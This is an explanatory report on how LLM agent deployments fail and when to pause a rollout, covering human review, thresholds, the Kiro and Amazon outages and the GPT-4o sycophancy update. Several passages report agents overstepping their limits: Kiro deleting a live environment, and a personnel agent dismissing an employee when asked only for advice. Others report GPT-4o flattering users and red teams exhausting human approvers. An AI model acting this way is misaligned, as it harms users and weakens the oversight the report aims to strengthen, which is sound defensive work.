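# Failure modes of LLM agent deployments and the warning signs that should pause a rollout

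## What it means to deploy an agent, and to pause the deployment

An LLM agent is a large language model that works towards a goal by taking actions through tools, such as running commands, searching a database or sending messages. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may wrongly delete a file or make a payment before anyone has checked. Companies and public bodies now use agents to change software, answer customers and handle records. Deploying an agent means putting it to work on tasks like these, where its actions have real effects. The organisation that does this is the deployer. The developer, which makes the model or the agent, may be the same organisation or a supplier.

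A careful deployer gives an agent more users, tasks or permissions in steps, a process called a rollout. The deployer can pause at any step. Whether anyone does depends on who reviews the agent's work and what they have agreed to do when it looks wrong.

### How an agent works in use

The model in an agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else, including supplying the model's instructions, tools, memory and limits. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools. If the model's output contains a tool call (structured text naming a tool and its inputs), the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops the loop.

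*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) describes a benchmark with a very simple version of this loop. Each model had 29 tools, could call one per round and had to finish within 20 rounds, a cap that keeps a failing model from running indefinitely. One task was to create two blank files in a named directory. Models were not told that the directory did not exist. A model could check first, create the directory on a guess, or try to write the file and recover from the error message. Recovery is possible only because the harness returns the error to the model.

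All of this text has to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Roig's runs allowed about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and instructions and tools took up less than 3,000 of them at the start. Every call and every result adds more text. When the window is full, the harness has to drop old text or replace it with a short summary, which engineers call compaction, and an early instruction can be lost. According to *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025), the system then behaves as though the instruction had never existed, and no error appears.

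Permissions determine which data the agent's account can read and which actions it can take. They are easy to confuse with instructions. The model will usually follow an instruction not to issue refunds above £50, but a payment system that rejects anything above £50 from the agent's account enforces the limit whatever the model produces. With an approval prompt, the harness stops before the action until a person approves or rejects it. How much this protects depends on what the prompt shows. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a Microsoft whitepaper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that asks whether it may send an email but shows neither the recipients nor the contents. The user agrees, and a sensitive document goes to people who should not have it.

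### A refund agent, from test to full use

Imagine an online kitchenware shop that receives 2,000 refund requests a day, all handled by clerks. The shop now builds an agent with four tools, which look up orders, retrieve the returns policy, pay refunds and write to customers. A clerk must approve any refund above £50.

The shop first tests the agent on 500 old requests for which it has the clerks' decisions on file, while the payment tool pays into a dummy account. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a government announcement, introduced a framework for organisations that deploy agents. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, tests before deployment should cover whether the agent completes the whole task, follows policy and uses tools accurately. In the shop's test, this means checking whether the agent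 closed the case, applied the 30-day rule, and called the payment tool with the right order and amount.

Suppose the agent makes no mistakes in 500 cases. An agent with a true error rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^500 chance of doing this, which is still 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. So a clean test rules out only error rates above about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence. At 2,000 requests a day, an error rate of 0.6% means 12 wrong decisions a day. The calculation also assumes that future customers will resemble those in the file, and that an agent that gets a case right once will get it right again. Vinay gives reasons to doubt the second assumption: the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, and many evaluations score only one run.

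The next step is a limited trial in which the agent handles 100 live requests a day and a clerk checks every refund before the money leaves. The trial should establish how the agent copes with customers who are angry, vague or lying, since live customers, unlike old files, answer back. It should also establish whether the clerk rejects incorrect refunds, and whether the alarm reaches someone who can switch the agent off when the payment system fails at night. The test could not establish either, because it involved no clerk and no alarm.

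In full use the agent handles all 2,000 daily requests, and clerks see only the refunds above £50. If these make up 15% of the total, clerks have 300 approvals a day, three times what the clerk read in the trial, while 1,700 decisions go out unread. The trial tested a different arrangement, in which a clerk checked every payment. Only continued measurement can show whether the results hold at this volume and over months, which is a reason to go to 500 and then 1,000 requests first. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* reports that the Singapore framework gives similar advice, to deploy gradually according to the level of risk and to monitor continuously, with failsafe mechanisms and alert thresholds. A threshold is a condition, stated in advance, that triggers a stated response.

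### Failures, near misses and warning signs

In one fault at this shop, the payment tool issues a refund but times out before confirming it, so the agent calls the tool again and the customer gets the money twice. The *failure mode* is the recurring pattern, here repeating an action after a lost confirmation. An *incident* is a single occurrence that causes harm, such as a customer receiving £38 twice on 3 March. A *near miss* is an occurrence in which something prevents the harm, such as the bank rejecting the second payment as a duplicate. A *warning sign* is an observation that suggests a failure is more likely than people had thought, whether or not any harm has occurred. The shop would have one if the share of orders with two payment calls in its log rose from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

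Warning signs include nearly all near misses, but also many indirect signs. If the clerks approve each refund in two seconds, the shop has reason to doubt that they would catch a wrong one, even if no refund has gone wrong yet. Indirect signs matter most for silent failures, which produce no error message and leave the output looking normal.

### Pausing, and the alternatives to it

A shop that sees such signs can *pause* the deployment, which means stopping the agent's use or its expansion for a time and intending to decide later whether to resume. OpenAI did this with an internal deployment in 2026. The mildest pause holds the agent at 100 requests a day instead of the planned 500, which delays whatever savings the shop expected. Pausing use is harder, because somebody has to handle the refund requests that customers keep making.

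That usually means a *rollback*, a return to an earlier version of the agent or to the way the clerks worked before it. The shop can return to the clerks only while it still employs people who know the job. *Narrowing the scope* leaves the agent running with fewer tasks or powers; it might draft each refund and leave the payment to a clerk. A *permanent shutdown* withdraws the agent's access for good. On the first day, a shutdown and a pause of use can look identical from outside, but a pause leaves a decision for later and needs someone who will make it. All of these steps apply to a single deployment; proposals to halt AI development as a whole are a separate debate.

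### Faults of the agent and faults of the deployment

Suppose the agent pays £400 on an order of £40. The wrong tool call is a fault in the agent. The deployment also has faults, because the payment account accepted the amount, no clerk saw it, and the shop found out from its bank statement three weeks later. As a rough test, a problem belongs to the deployment if it would still have occurred had a careless new clerk made the same mistake.

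Roig read 900 runs of three models from 2025 by hand and found four recurring patterns in how agents fail: acting before checking the facts, replacing something missing with a plausible substitute, being misled by irrelevant data, and breaking down under load, with malformed tool calls or endless loops. In the shop, substitution would mean refunding the nearest match when a customer gives an order number that does not exist. Roig works for Kamiwaza, the company behind the benchmark, and the three models scored between 58.5% and 92.2% on it, so the frequencies are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The patterns are more likely to last. A better model would make fewer wrong payments, but the shop would still learn of each one three weeks late.

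It is not always clear whether a failure is the agent's or the deployer's. Vinay points out that when a prompt is ambiguous, the model settles on one reading without asking, and engineers then blame its reasoning when the confusion was in the prompt. The answer also depends on what counts as part of the agent. Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance*, a law firm's summary of advice from several governments, counts permissions among the parts of each agent, along with its model, tools and memory. But the deployer grants those permissions, so it makes more sense to attribute mistakes in them to the deployer.

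### What the existing catalogues cover

Researchers and security bodies have published several catalogues of failure modes. They have much more on the agent than on the organisation around it.

Vinay's taxonomy has fifteen failure modes in three groups of five. Reasoning failures, such as invented facts and endless planning loops, arise inside the model. Input and context failures come from what the model receives, such as ambiguous prompts, lost context, or instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. System and operational failures occur where the output meets other software, as when a model calls a tool that does not exist or produces a valid output that breaks a business rule. Vinay drew the list from published research and describes no collection of incidents behind it, so it does not show how often each mode occurs in practice. Version drift, Vinay's term for changes in behaviour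 after a model update, appears in the abstract and a later discussion but is not one of the fifteen. The taxonomy barely covers the organisation's role. It includes loss of quality through cost-cutting as a mode, but people who skip their checks come up only under overconfidence, as an effect of the model's assured tone. It does not cover who should do the checking or who may stop the agent.

Bryan and colleagues list 27 failure modes, separating security failures from harms to users or society, and failures new with agents from those familiar from other AI systems. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) says the list draws on attacks on Microsoft's own agents by its red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses), consultation across the company, and interviews with outside practitioners. The list includes organisational knowledge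 loss. In the example given, a firm hands its financial records to an agent, loses access when the supplier goes out of business, and has nobody left who knows how to produce the accounts. But the entry for defeated human review assumes an attacker, and no entry covers a rollout without a stopping condition.

The second version, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), moved further towards attacks. All seven modes it adds concern attacks or information that helps an attacker. The evidence is better than before because it comes from twelve months of red-team work against deployed agents, though the announcement reports frequencies only as "high" or "very high". The red team exploited human approval most consistently, in part by wearing people down with requests. But a red team learns what happens under attack during an engagement, so it is unlikely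 to discover that a shop's clerks stopped reading approval requests in the fourth month when nobody was attacking.

OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, released a list of ten risks for agents in December 2025. OWASP (2025) says that the list had over 100 contributors and that its review board included members from the US standards institute NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links six of the ten risks to a known incident or exploit. The risk closest to an organisational failure is the exploitation of trust, in which polished explanations lead people to approve harmful actions. The list's overlap with Microsoft's is weaker confirmation than it looks because, as Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention, Microsoft's document refers to earlier OWASP work and two leaders of Microsoft's red team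 sat on the OWASP review board.

In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from six agencies in five countries. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), the guidance they published, treats accountability as one of five classes of risk, alongside privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, and structure.

### Five failures of deployment

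Much of what the catalogues cover only thinly falls under five headings. In *skipped review*, an action takes effect without a check that could have rejected it, or the reviewer just clicks to approve it. *Missing thresholds* means that nobody stated in advance what would make the deployer stop. *Lost continuity* means that something the deployment relied on is gone, such as an instruction, a model version or an employee who knew the work. With *ignored costs*, the deployer counts, for example, the hours its clerks save but not the hours they spend correcting refunds. *Excess authority* is access beyond what the task needs. Bryan and colleagues give the example of an agent with access to every function of the personnel system. A manager asks it for advice about an underperforming employee, and it dismisses the employee.

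These five categories are a practical division, and one incident can fall under several. The £400 refund required an account with no cap (excess authority) and a payment that no clerk saw (skipped review). If the shop had no daily limit at which payments stop, a threshold was also missing. If the bookkeeper who used to compare refunds with orders every evening had left in the spring, continuity was lost too. Fixing any one of these failures might have prevented or limited the loss, so none of them should be singled out as the true cause.

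## Review that is skipped or empty

Nobody checked the £400 refund before it was paid. A deployment can lack a real review, whether by a person or by software, in three ways. The deployer may never have required one, usually because the agent works under the account of an employee who is allowed to act alone. People may waive a required review because they are short of time. Or the reviewer may approve without checking, which makes the review *empty*.

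A kitchenware shop's agent might pay refunds below £50 without review because the shop never required one. When requests pile up in the week after Christmas, the manager might raise that limit to £200 "for now". A clerk might also approve 300 refunds in ten minutes without really reviewing any of them. Empty reviews are the hardest to find afterwards because a careless approval leaves the same log entry as a careful one.

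### The Kiro outage of December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon's cloud business AWS sells and also uses itself, had played a part in an AWS outage in mid-December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers operating them and gave them the same permissions. A change like this would normally need a second person's approval, but these engineers did not need it. The newspaper counted two outages, which a senior AWS employee called "small but entirely foreseeable". The employee said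 engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening.

Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer enquired about it. AWS adds in CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

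Both sides agree that a service failed in December, that engineers were using an AI tool at the time, and that someone had broader access than intended. They also agree that AWS then made peer review mandatory for access to live production systems. They disagree about the cause and about the second outage, which according to the Financial Times involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. So a second event seems to have occurred, and the dispute is about which part of the company it affected. Only the newspaper's sources say that the first outage lasted 13 hours and involved a deletion. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted or address what Kiro had done.

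Whether this was user error or AI error, one person's access was enough to take down a live service. Amazon's main defence is that any tool or any engineer could have done the same, which means the deployment had a fault whoever made the mistake. Nobody had required a second reviewer before, so requiring one is the natural remedy.

Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action. If that setting was on in December, somebody approved the deletion, and the approval was either empty or mistaken. If an engineer had switched it off, nobody was asked. Neither account of the incident establishes which happened, and the two failures need different remedies. An organisation can forbid engineers to switch off the prompt, but that won't stop an engineer from approving every request.

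Even a prompt that works as intended is a poor substitute for a second person. Companies ask a colleague to approve a change because people are bad at seeing faults in their own work and want to get it finished. An engineer who runs an agent did not write the change and has to review it as an outsider would, but the access system treats him as its author and requires no one else's approval. Two people would have understood the change before the agent was introduced, and now it may be that no one does. This loss of review is one consequence of letting agents inherit permissions, which also has wider dangers.

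### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

The Kiro case is fairly easy because a required second approval might well have stopped the deletion, but Amazon's next incidents are a harder case. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week in March 2026, one of which kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. More than 22,000 users reported problems during an outage that month that Amazon attributed to "a software code deployment" (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*).

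There are again two versions of what followed. In the newspapers' version, based on internal documents, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, devoted a weekly meeting to the outages. The Financial Times saw two drafts of a document for that meeting. The earlier draft listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that Treadwell had admitted that safeguards for using generative AI were not fully established, and that he planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the site. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted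 changes.

Amazon denies most of this. It says that the meeting was routine, that the outages were unrelated to one another, and that none of them involved code written by AI. According to the company, only one involved an AI tool at all, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool ("an agent" in the wording Roytburg quotes) had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

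Amazon's denial can be partly reconciled with the reporting. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them. If the two-review rule covered every change to those systems, Amazon could have added reviewers and still truthfully denied making a rule about AI. That explanation doesn't work for the senior approval that the Financial Times described, so either Amazon or the Financial Times is wrong on that point. The deleted phrase doesn't prove much about the cause. It shows that somebody at Amazon suspected a pattern and that somebody preferred not to have it in the document.

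Even if Amazon's version is entirely correct, having a person between the AI tool and the live system did not prevent the outage. In that account, an engineer asked the tool for advice, read it, and carried it out. The engineer could have rejected the advice, and that is all many organisations mean when they promise to keep a human in the loop.

The engineer could have accepted the advice without being careless, because he presumably didn't know how the system currently worked and so had no obvious reason to doubt it. If he had opened the wiki himself, he might have noticed that nobody had edited the page for two years, a detail that a summary may leave out. Similarly, in Bryan and colleagues' example of an email prompt, the user approves a message without seeing the recipients. In both cases, the reviewer has nothing to check the output against. For the check to work, the deployer has to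 give the reviewer some information that did not come through the agent, such as the source page and its date, or the result of a trial run.

Amazon draws a different lesson. It says its systems allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have had, which suggests limiting how far any one change can spread. Such limits would help no matter who made the mistake, which is a good reason not to rely on review alone. But Amazon's lesson does not explain why the review failed. It would also be wrong to blame the wiki for the six-hour outage in particular, since Amazon has not said which incidents the bad advice caused.

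Neither of these cases shows anyone waiving a required review to save time, although some of the conditions for it were present. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* reports that engineers said they had to deal with more urgent incidents each day because of job cuts. Amazon disputes that the cuts led to more disruptions. Incentives may also matter, because engineers judged by how much AI they use have little reason to hold up AI-written changes. In November 2026, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon had revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use.

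### More changes than anyone can read

Reviewers can come under time pressure even without a bad manager or job cuts. Suppose a software team has ten reviewers, who each do 12 reviews in an eight-hour day. They have 40 minutes for each review and can do 120 a day, enough to cover the team's 110 daily changes. Then the developers start using coding agents, and the team produces 230 changes a day.

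The reviewers still have 4,800 minutes between them, which is now about 21 minutes per change. If they take 40 minutes for each, they finish 120 reviews a day and leave another 110 changes waiting. After five days the backlog is 550 changes, more than four days' work even if no new changes arrive. However conscientious the reviewers are, the team's options are to hire ten more, an expense that estimates of the savings from agents can easily omit, or to let nearly half of the changes through unread.

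*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software to businesses. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before the developer merges it into the main code. The data run from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. By the end of the study period, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests per month as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored.

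| | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
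| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's total volume grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The percentages in the table understate the change because the later ones are shares of a much larger total. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were about 310 in the later one. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, but with 1.5 times as many reviewers, the number per reviewer stayed nearly the same. This estimate is rough because it assumes the percentages and the volumes have the same baseline, but it agrees with a more direct count by He and colleagues, in which the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem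 to have had a fixed amount of attention to give, so the extra work was either approved without comment or had no human review.

A reviewer who approves a pull request without comment may still have read it carefully, since a correct two-line fix can leave nothing to say. Half of the pull requests were already getting silent approvals before the increase. Reviewers also weren't singling out AI-written code for lighter review. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that the AI-authored ones were no less likely to receive a human review. Those pull requests also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. Review became thinner across the board because there was more to review, and this would presumably have happened if people had written the extra code.

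The pull requests also grew, so the calculation above understates how rushed reviewers are. A reviewer who used to have 40 minutes for 35 lines and now has 21 minutes for 61 lines must read more than three times as fast.

This is a single, atypical company. It was keen on AI and did not limit developers' spending on the tools, and He and colleagues treat its gain in output as an upper bound. Its developers also chose when to start using AI, which leaves the size of the effect uncertain. The figures on review coverage simply describe what happened at this firm, and firms with a smaller increase in output should expect less strain.

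### What flat revert rates can show

He and colleagues found no sign that quality collapsed, even though a third of changes went in without human review. The merge rate fell by six percentage points. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier one, fell slightly as a share of the total. In the week after merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other pull requests, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. They seem to have been busier in general, without spending an unusual share of their time on repairs.

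Reverts did not surge when review coverage fell, which is evidence that human review had not been stopping a lot of broken code. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, and they note that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is becoming harder to maintain.

A revert rate misses many faults, because a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is the best response. A silent failure, such as a report that has been wrong by 2% since March, never leads to a revert, and people who read less of the code will notice fewer faults. Developers may also prefer a new fix to a revert when a coding agent can write the fix in minutes. At this company, bug fixes per developer did grow faster than pull requests as a whole, by 2.6 times against 1.8, but the data don't distinguish repairs to old code from repairs to new code.

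The number of failures can also grow while the revert rate stays flat. At a constant revert rate of 2%, the team in the example would go from about two bad changes a day to nearly five, and its customers would notice the increase. At the company in the study, reverts per developer rose by 1.4 times. A misspelt label also counts as much toward the rate as an outage that stops all purchases. The merge rate is even less informative because it depends on the reviews whose quality is in doubt. A team that approved every change without reading it would have a very high merge rate.

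The figures may have stayed flat because many of the earlier human reviews weren't catching much either, in which case the company lost little by dropping them. Or the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. The revert rate would look the same in both cases, and also if faults were accumulating that nobody had found yet, so it is weak evidence that dropping human review was safe. Reviewing is also one way a team learns how its own code works, and the revert rate doesn't measure that.

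### Why people approve without checking

Reviewers may approve without checking because checking is slow and errors are rare, rather than because they are lazy. The clerks at the kitchenware shop have 300 refunds to approve a day, and if the agent is wrong in 0.6% of cases, fewer than two of those refunds are wrong. Checking each one properly might take two minutes, or ten hours in all, while approving each one after two seconds takes ten minutes. A clerk who approves them that quickly will be right more than 99% of the time, will hear no complaints for days, and will probably conclude that checking was unnecessary.

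*Approval fatigue* and *automation bias* are separate problems, and both are involved here. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention caused by the sheer number of requests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output because it is usually right, even when available information contradicts it. Sending clerks fewer requests should relieve fatigue, but it doesn't reduce misplaced trust, which gets worse as the agent improves. If the error rate fell to one in 10,000, a clerk approving 300 refunds a day would see a wrong one only about every 33 days, and few people could stay alert for that long.

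He and colleagues found that silent approvals doubled while commented reviews stayed level. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would sensible triage, if reviewers saved their comments for the changes that most needed them, and the counts cannot separate the two. He and colleagues also cite older research on the risk that people rely too much on machines when they cannot keep up with what they are supervising. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer thinks human approval breaks down under repetition because people "are not terribly consistent". That is one expert's opinion, reported by a small local news site, but it fits what happened when Microsoft's red team wore people down with requests until they approved an attack.

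Code review may even be a favourable case, because the reviewer sees finished work and can read it in any order. A permission prompt interrupts someone in the middle of a task, often shows a single command without its context, and holds up the work until the person answers. Prompts are also more frequent, since one task may involve dozens of actions. People are unlikely to check them more carefully than they check code, so the figures from code review are better read as an optimistic estimate for prompts.

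### Whether automated review can replace people

If people cannot keep up with reviewing, perhaps they should leave it to software. An automated reviewer reads the three-hundredth change the same way it read the first, and it works at night. He and colleagues' company came close to testing this when automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%, and nothing visibly broke. People are also an imperfect standard for comparison, since even careful review misses faults, as it did with some in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

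The main worry is that automated reviewers may all miss the same faults. Suppose two reviewers each miss a fifth of the faults. If their misses are independent, only 4% of faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, 20% do, and the second reviewer adds nothing. An agent's work often goes to a reviewer built on the same model or a similar one, which makes shared misses more likely.

Some evidence comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The AI reviewers did well individually, and 81.8% of the points that only they raised were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. A panel of three AI reviewers flagged 83.0% of the places in a paper that the human panel did, but made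 only 46.3% of the human panel's specific criticisms. A human and an AI reviewer overlapped in only 5.1% of cases, so a mixed pair raises a wider range of criticisms than two AIs.

The study looked at reviews of scientific papers, not pull requests, and it measured overlap in the criticisms that reviewers raised, not in the errors they missed. With those reservations, it supports adding AI reviewers to human ones more than it supports replacing every human. He et al. note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated code reviewers, so deployers who rely on one today have to test it on their own work.

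Amazon's outdated wiki page is a useful test of the proposal. An automated reviewer that consulted the same page would have found the advice correct, and a second engineer probably would have too. A check against another source, such as the live system's actual configuration, would have helped, and software can make that comparison at least as well as a person. In a case like this, it seems to matter less whether the reviewer is human than whether it has its own source of information.

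Software can therefore do much of the reading, and for small changes that are easy to undo it may do all of it. People are still needed where a mistake would be hard to reverse, and where the automated reviewer shares a model or a source with the agent it is checking. He and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which pull requests may go through without a human, to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. Without that advance decision, a company may leave a third of its changes to software because the queue is long, rather than because it has examined that class of change and judged the risk acceptable. It has then waived human review without knowing which changes no person has read.

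### Signs that review has stopped working

The most obvious sign is an approval rate close to 100%, but it is ambiguous because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.4% of actions if the agent were right 99.4% of the time. To interpret the rate, the deployer needs an independent estimate of how often the agent is wrong, and can get one by having someone re-examine a random sample without time pressure. If 3% of the sampled actions are wrong and the reviewers reject 0.1% of actions, they are catching at most one error in thirty.

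Shrinking review time is easier to interpret, provided one looks at individual reviews. Nobody reads 61 lines of unfamiliar code in 20 seconds. Aggregate figures can be badly misleading. At He and colleagues' company, the time within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished peaked at about 66 hours and then fell in early 2026. Pull requests that got a human comment still took around 73 hours by the same measure, up from about 63 before the increase. The overall figure fell because more changes were skipping this slower queue, but a manager who saw only that figure would have concluded that the bottleneck was clearing. A deployer should therefore be suspicious when waiting times fall and nobody has added reviewers or reduced the volume of changes.

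The deployer can also use the same records to check what share of changes no person has looked at, how many approvals carry a comment, and whether rejections have stopped since the volume went up. To find changes that didn't require review, it can search the logs of its live systems for those that took effect on the sole authority of a person running an agent. Such a search would have found the change behind the December outage, as well as any earlier changes that went through the same way but happened to do no harm.

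Some reviews look fine by all these measures because the reviewer spent a plausible amount of time on the change and left a remark. To test these reviews, the deployer can pick a few approved changes each week and ask the reviewer what the change does, what it might break, and how they knew it was right. A reviewer who can only repeat the agent's summary did not check it against anything. In the wiki case, asking how the reviewer knew the change was right would have led to the outdated page.

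## Rollouts without a stated stopping point

Suppose the kitchenware shop rechecks a random sample of requests and finds that the agent paid a wrong refund in 3% of them. The manager is alarmed, the developer expects the figure to settle down, and the finance director points out that the agent still saves money. All three may have a point, but nobody decided before the launch what error rate would be too high. Because of this *missing threshold*, the agent keeps paying refunds while they argue.

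Without a stated threshold, a rollout tends to continue because only stopping it requires a decision. Whoever proposes to stop also has to persuade colleagues who have already announced the launch, moved clerks to other work and budgeted for the savings. They would have agreed on a threshold more easily before the launch, when nobody knew what the results would be.

### Thresholds that nobody measures, enforces or keeps

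A shop that has a threshold may still fail to stop. If it has promised to stop at 2% but nobody samples the refunds, it needs someone to do the sampling rather than another rule. Or the night clerk may see the figure pass 2% while the only person who can switch the agent off is asleep. Or the figure may reach 2% in December, and the manager may raise the limit to 3% because December is a bad time to stop.

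It can be hard to tell a moved threshold from an honest revision. OpenAI has rules for models that might cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before it revised these rules in April 2025, the company had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Under the revised rules, it would consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

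OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the exception for rivals more narrowly. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it confirms the rival's release, judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and remains more protective than the rival. Publishing these conditions in advance is better than inventing an exception on the day, since outsiders can check at least some of them. The timing is less reassuring. By June 2025, about two months after the revision, OpenAI's models were approaching the framework's High level in biology. The company may have been planning sensibly for that point, or it may have been replacing an old rule that was about to become inconvenient.

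### The parts of a threshold

A usable threshold specifies what the deployer measures, over which cases and what period, what number is too high, who acts when it is reached, and what they do. Developers of the most capable models already publish some of these details. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the protections are ready, timetables for testing, and arrangements for oversight.

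The refund agent needs at least two thresholds, one that a single event triggers and one based on a rate.

| | Another customer's data disclosed | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| What the shop measures | Messages containing another customer's name, address or order details | Refunds that break the returns policy or have the wrong amount |
| Over which cases | Every message the agent sends | 100 requests a day, picked at random, including those no clerk read |
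| What number | 1 | 15 |
| Over what period | At any time | Any seven days in a row |
| Who acts | The support manager on duty, day or night | The head of customer service or a named deputy |
| What they do | Cut off the agent's access to orders and messages within 15 minutes and pass its open cases to clerks | Hand all payments back to clerks the same day and let the agent only draft refunds |

One disclosure is enough to pause the rollout, because the shop cannot take it back. It also suggests that the agent can open records it shouldn't have access to, so another disclosure may follow within minutes. The manager should pause on suspicion and investigate afterwards. The definition of a disclosure still needs care, because staff will soon ignore an alarm that goes off for every gift. If a customer sends a casserole dish to her sister, for example, a message to the customer that mentions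 the sister's address is not a disclosure.

A single wrong refund can't be the trigger for stopping the rollout, since the clerks made mistakes too. Say the shop handles 2,000 requests a day, the clerks got 1% of them wrong, a wrong refund costs £30 on average, and the agent saves £900 a day in wages. Thirty extra wrong refunds a day, or 1.5% of requests, would wipe out the saving, so the agent stops paying for itself at an error rate of 2.5%. The shop sets its limit at 2% to leave room for costs it hasn't counted. It samples 700 requests a week, and 2% of those is 14, so a fifteenth error in the sample puts the agent over the limit.

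The measurement period matters as much as the error limit. If the shop applied the 2% limit to each day's sample of 100, an agent exactly as good as the clerks would exceed it by chance about once every 12 or 13 days. A full week's sample is more reliable but takes longer to collect, so the shop should act as soon as it finds the fifteenth error. If the agent suddenly started getting 10% of requests wrong, the sample would reach 15 errors on the second day. By that evening the agent would have paid about 400 wrong refunds, worth £12,000. The threshold limits that loss but doesn't prevent it, so the shop would also want a daily cap in the payment system.

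### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a fairly frank account of how the update came to be released.

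OpenAI used automated tests to score the model on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also talked to it to assess how it behaved. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and looking at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

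The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It released the update because users had liked the model, and it has since called this the wrong decision.

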